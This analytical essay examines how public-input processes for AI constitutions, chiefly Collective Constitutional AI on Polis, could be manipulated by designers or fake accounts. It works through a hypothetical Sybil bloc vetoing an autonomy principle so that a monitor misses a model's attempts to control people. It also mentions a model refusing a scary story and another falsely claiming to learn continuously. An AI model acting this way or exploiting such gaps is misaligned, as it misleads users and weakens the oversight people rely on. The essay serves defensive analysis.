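A developer can also run its own consultation and decide whom to invite, what to ask and how to combine the answers. The result can become the standard for training and judging a model. False participants can distort the result, as they can in survey panels and public dockets, but the organisers' choices can also shift the baseline.

The most fully documented example is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tests ways of giving the public a say in AI development. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe its methods and results. (The Huang of the leaderboard study is a different researcher.)

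### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Anthropic trains its models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a written list of principles replaces much of the human preference labelling. A grader model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. The list, called a constitution, is therefore the baseline for judging answers. Anthropic's staff had written the existing constitution, and the project tested what would happen if the public wrote it instead.

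The survey company PureSpectrum recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the national population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers accepted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. In pilots without this screen, many people submitted confused or off-topic statements.

Participants used Polis, an open-source website on which people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

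The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity. That left 275 statements.

Polis then sorted the participants into opinion groups. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain, it uses PCA, the method behind the Abilene detector, to draw a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together. A clustering algorithm tries dividing the map into two, three, four or five groups and picks the number that separates people best. In this case it found two. Each statement s gets a score for agreement across groups:

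C(s) = P₁(s) × P₂(s) × …

Here P₁ is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with s, P₂ is the share of the second, and so on. To avoid extreme estimates when there are few votes, Polis adds 1 to the number who agree and 2 to the number of votes before dividing.

The organisers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed 85% agreement in each. More than half of the statements scored lower, including one that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare. The organisers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles.

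### How the public's principles changed the model

Huang and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on public input and the other written by Anthropic. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters found the two about equally helpful and judged Anthropic's model slightly more harmless, by 22 points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's shorter, earlier account, reports no significant difference.

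Single principles sometimes had visible effects. One principle in the public's constitution favoured the "least scary" response, and the model trained on it refused to tell a scary story that the other model wrote. Another principle favoured responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model claimed to learn continuously, while the other correctly said it did not. The researchers chose prompts that were likely to reveal such differences, so these examples suggest that adding or removing one statement can matter, but not how often it would.

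The project had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. Anthropic also thinks training both models on the same prompts was probably a mistake, because those prompts may have had little relevance to some of the public's principles.

### OpenAI's collective alignment work

OpenAI has used public opinion to revise its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI had failed to turn this document into a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes a 2023 pilot with the Collective Intelligence Project that asked Americans which AI risks concerned them most. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had been running pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

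The latest round with published results appears to be the one in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI chose prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

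The 80% figure is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences. It may sometimes have agreed with participants because of that training rather than because of the Model Spec.

OpenAI looked for changes to the document in two ways. A researcher proposed some after reading the participants' views, and a model proposed others and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. False rankings could therefore both prompt a change and seem to confirm it. Staff reviewed every proposal, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest because of principle or feasibility. This review could stop a harmful change caused by false participants, but it also lets the company overrule genuine participants. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

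OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an undated later statement, says the company is still investing in collective alignment.

### Baum's taxonomy applied to the project

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) classifies ways to manipulate an AI system that takes its values from society as a whole. Any such system requires decisions about standing (who counts), measurement (how to find out what each person values) and aggregation (how to combine the results). When building the process, designers might give standing only to allies, ask loaded questions, or combine answers in a way that resembles gerrymandering. Once the process is running, others might keep opponents from taking part, change what people value through propaganda, or kill opponents, which would be effective in any system that counts only living people.

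Applied to Collective Constitutional AI, the categories look like this:

| | Choices in the design | Possible manipulation in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | American adults who already followed AI | False panel members, or pressure on some people to stay away |
| Measurement | Starting statements, instructions and moderation criteria | Dishonest votes, propaganda, or biased decisions about particular statements |
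| Aggregation | Scoring formula, cut-off, merging and rewording | False participants who change the opinion groups |

The last cell of Baum's table is empty. Baum treats any interference with how values are combined as a change to the design, even when a hacker is responsible. That classification works for a fixed formula, but Polis computes its groups from the votes, so participants can change how it combines votes without altering its software.

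Manipulation by designers is especially hard to detect because the method they choose would not reveal their motive. Baum points out that they could list several ethically defensible methods, predict which would give the result they want, and choose that one.

Collective Constitutional AI involved many such choices. The organisers removed three quarters of the statements in moderation. They also merged ten statements about objectivity into four, which would reduce that idea's influence if training draws on each principle equally often. Anthropic says keeping duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and that it is not sure it chose correctly. After the public had finished, Anthropic also reduced the weight of harmlessness data in training until human evaluations improved. It did this because early versions of both models apologised constantly.

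Nothing suggests that the organisers tried to steer the result. They disclosed these choices and published the votes. But a less scrupulous developer could make similar choices for its own benefit and still truthfully say that the public wrote the principles.

### Why tactical voting cannot be ruled out

Real participants can also manipulate measurement by misreporting their views. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about voting rules that use people's rankings to pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and no one person always decides the result, then in some situation someone can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

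For example, eleven people choose how an AI system should give criticism by default. It can be frank, be gentle, or ask the user.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Frank | Ask | Gentle |
| 4 | Gentle | Ask | Frank |
| 3 | Ask | Gentle | Frank |

Suppose the option with the most first choices wins, and a tie preserves the existing default, Frank. If everyone votes honestly, Frank and Gentle tie, so Frank stays. One of the three people who prefer Ask can get their second choice instead of their third by voting for Gentle, which then wins 5 to 4.

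A runoff removes this incentive but creates another. The rule eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. With honest rankings, Ask goes out and Gentle beats Frank 7 to 4. But if one supporter of Frank puts Ask first, Frank has 3 first choices, while Gentle and Ask have 4 each. Frank goes out and Ask beats Gentle 7 to 4, so the person who lied again gets a second choice instead of a third.

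The theorem does not imply that lying usually helps a voter or that all rules are equally easy to manipulate. The tactical voter in the first vote needed to know only how many people supported each option, while in the runoff the voter also had to predict the order of elimination and other people's second choices. Nobody has a reason to lie in a majority vote between two options, or when one ballot is drawn at random and its first choice is adopted. However, a random draw could select a view held by one person in a thousand.

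Polis does not choose a single winner from rankings, so this version of the theorem does not apply to it directly. But because the number of ideas was fixed at 95, including one statement could mean leaving out another. A participant who mildly liked one statement and strongly liked another near the cut-off could help the second by voting against the first, but would have had to guess which statements were near the cut-off. A minimum score set in advance would remove most of this incentive, because including one statement would no longer exclude another.

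### How a false opinion group could gain a veto

Requiring agreement across groups protects minorities from a large majority. *Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, explains that even one small group can block a statement if its members unite against it. This is deliberate, but it gives an attacker a reason to create such a group.

No published test of this attack on Polis appears to exist, so the following example is a hypothetical calculation. Suppose 1,000 genuine participants form two groups of 500 and all vote on the statement that the AI must respect human autonomy. In each group, 90% agree. The attacker adds 50 fake participants, who all vote to disagree.

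| Where the 50 false participants end up | Agreement in each group | Score | Above 0.723? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false participants | 90%, 90% | 0.81 | Yes |
| Inside one of the genuine groups | 90%, 82% | 0.73 | Yes, narrowly |
| In a third group of their own | 90%, 90%, 2% | 0.02 | No |

The false votes would reduce agreement only from 90% to 86% in a simple count, but they reduce the score almost to zero when they form their own group. With a fixed cut-off of 0.723, even an additional group with five votes against and 45 in favour would block the statement, because every additional group multiplies the score by another number below 1.

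Polis would treat the false participants as a group only if they voted alike on many other statements, and a bloc of 5% might still not be distinct enough. But they could stand out more than genuine participants by voting on every statement. Genuine participants voted on an average of about 38 of the 275 statements. Polis fills in missing votes with averages, which pulls people who vote on few statements towards the centre of the map, and it corrects for this only partly.

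Fifty false accounts that voted on every statement would make up less than 5% of participants but cast more than a quarter of the votes, because the 38,252 genuine votes were spread over 275 statements, an average of at most 139 each. The false accounts might then not need to form their own group to make a statement fail. If they all joined a genuine group that had cast 70 votes on the autonomy statement, that group's agreement would fall to about 52% and the statement would fail.

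Inserting an unpopular principle would be much harder than removing a popular one, because the genuine groups would still have to agree with it. But removing one may be enough for an attacker. If the constitution no longer mentions autonomy, a grader or monitor that relies on the constitution may be less likely to flag a model's attempts to control people. Other principles may overlap with the missing one, however, and the attacker would have to block those too.

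An operator could limit how many votes each participant casts, look for accounts that vote alike, or check which principles still qualify when the groups are drawn differently. The last check is useful even without an attacker, because the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* says there is no single right way to identify groups. Ignoring very small groups would weaken a false bloc, but it would also take the veto away from a genuine minority.

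Genuine minorities may not have a veto in Collective Constitutional AI. A statement needed support in both groups, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is not quite right to criticise the process as a kind of majority rule. But a minority scattered across the two groups, or too small to form a third, could still lose to the majority around it.

### Evidence from Community Notes

The closest tests concern Community Notes, a system on the social network X that adds corrections to misleading posts. It also looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, but it uses a different formula. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain that it models user u's rating of note n as

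μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

where μ is the average rating, i_u is how generously the user rates notes in general, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the user and the note. If a note appeals to only one side, the last term accounts for its support. If both sides like it, the note's own score i_n rises, and X normally shows the note once that score exceeds about 0.40.

Selvam and colleagues found that coordinated accounts could appear to hold opposing views and then support the same note. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a score below the median, fewer than ten additional ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% over the threshold. The study tested only the core formula, without X's other protections against coordinated voting. X has since added defences based on the results. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes.

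False raters can also block notes, which is closer to the veto in the Polis example. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters could suppress all the helpful notes they targeted while barely affecting the others. The system failed completely when they made up 5% to 20% of raters, depending on how polarised the other raters were.

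These results show that a requirement for agreement between opposing groups can fail in both directions when one actor controls accounts on each side. They do not give a failure rate for Polis, which multiplies agreement across groups instead of placing users on a scale of viewpoints.

### The dispute over an outside standard

Baum argues that the public's combined values cannot settle which influences on those values are legitimate. Ethics teaching and disinformation can both change what people want, and a later vote counts both kinds of change equally. The public also cannot choose the method for finding out what it wants, since that choice would already require a method. Baum concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard. They could also limit public choice to matters where it does no serious harm by that standard.

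Huang and colleagues defend public input on grounds of procedural fairness, an idea they take from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. People may accept principles they dislike if the process gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. Random selection helps because an attacker cannot join just by volunteering, and deliberation lets participants hear objections before they decide. Transparency lets outsiders check the organisers' work.

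Collective Constitutional AI had only some of these protections. PureSpectrum matched participants to the population, which is not the same as selecting them at random. Participants voted on one another's statements without discussing them, and Huang and colleagues suggest adding discussion in future. Anyone can regroup the published votes, but the data are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check who cast them.

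Discussions among thousands of people are difficult to organise. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) explains that large online systems lose some of the richness of discussion in order to include more participants, and suggests that language models could restore it. But *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (2025) warns that participants can submit text that manipulates a model helping to write a consensus statement.

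These defences do not fully answer Baum, because "nobody should have an arbitrary advantage" is itself a standard that comes from outside the vote. The disagreement is over how much outside standards should decide. Giving each person one vote leaves the content of the constitution open, while requiring that no constitution permit cruelty removes some choices from the public.

Supporters of public input can also object that developers might use the standard to serve their own interests. Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* says that a small number of developers now set AI systems' values with little opportunity for the public to contribute. If those developers also decided which public influences were legitimate, they could dismiss unwelcome results as manipulation. Baum concedes that designers can manipulate any ethical framework, including one that ignores public opinion.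 A standard is still needed, but this is a good reason to have someone other than the developer write and apply it.

The question becomes more pressing if the public revises a constitution repeatedly, as *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes. The paper also raises the question of who should have custody of the document, and warns that a constitution loses its function if it changes too easily. As with other baselines, comparing each new version with the original would expose gradual tampering, but reviewers would still have to decide which differences reflect a real change in public values.

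### Whether anyone has manipulated such a process

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone manipulating public input on an AI system's values. This is weak evidence that these processes are secure, because attackers have had little to gain. Baum noted in 2024 that few AI systems were based on society's combined values, and that people used those few mainly for research. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that major developers have explored public input but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted it.

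*What we think about Polis*, a review by another group working on digital participation, says that Sybil attacks make Polis hard to use outside trusted communities. Recruiting participants through a survey company helps only as far as the company can verify its members.

Anthropic removed some participants from Collective Constitutional AI as invalid and published the voting data from before and after their removal. Outsiders could search the data for signs of coordination, though nobody appears to have reported doing so.
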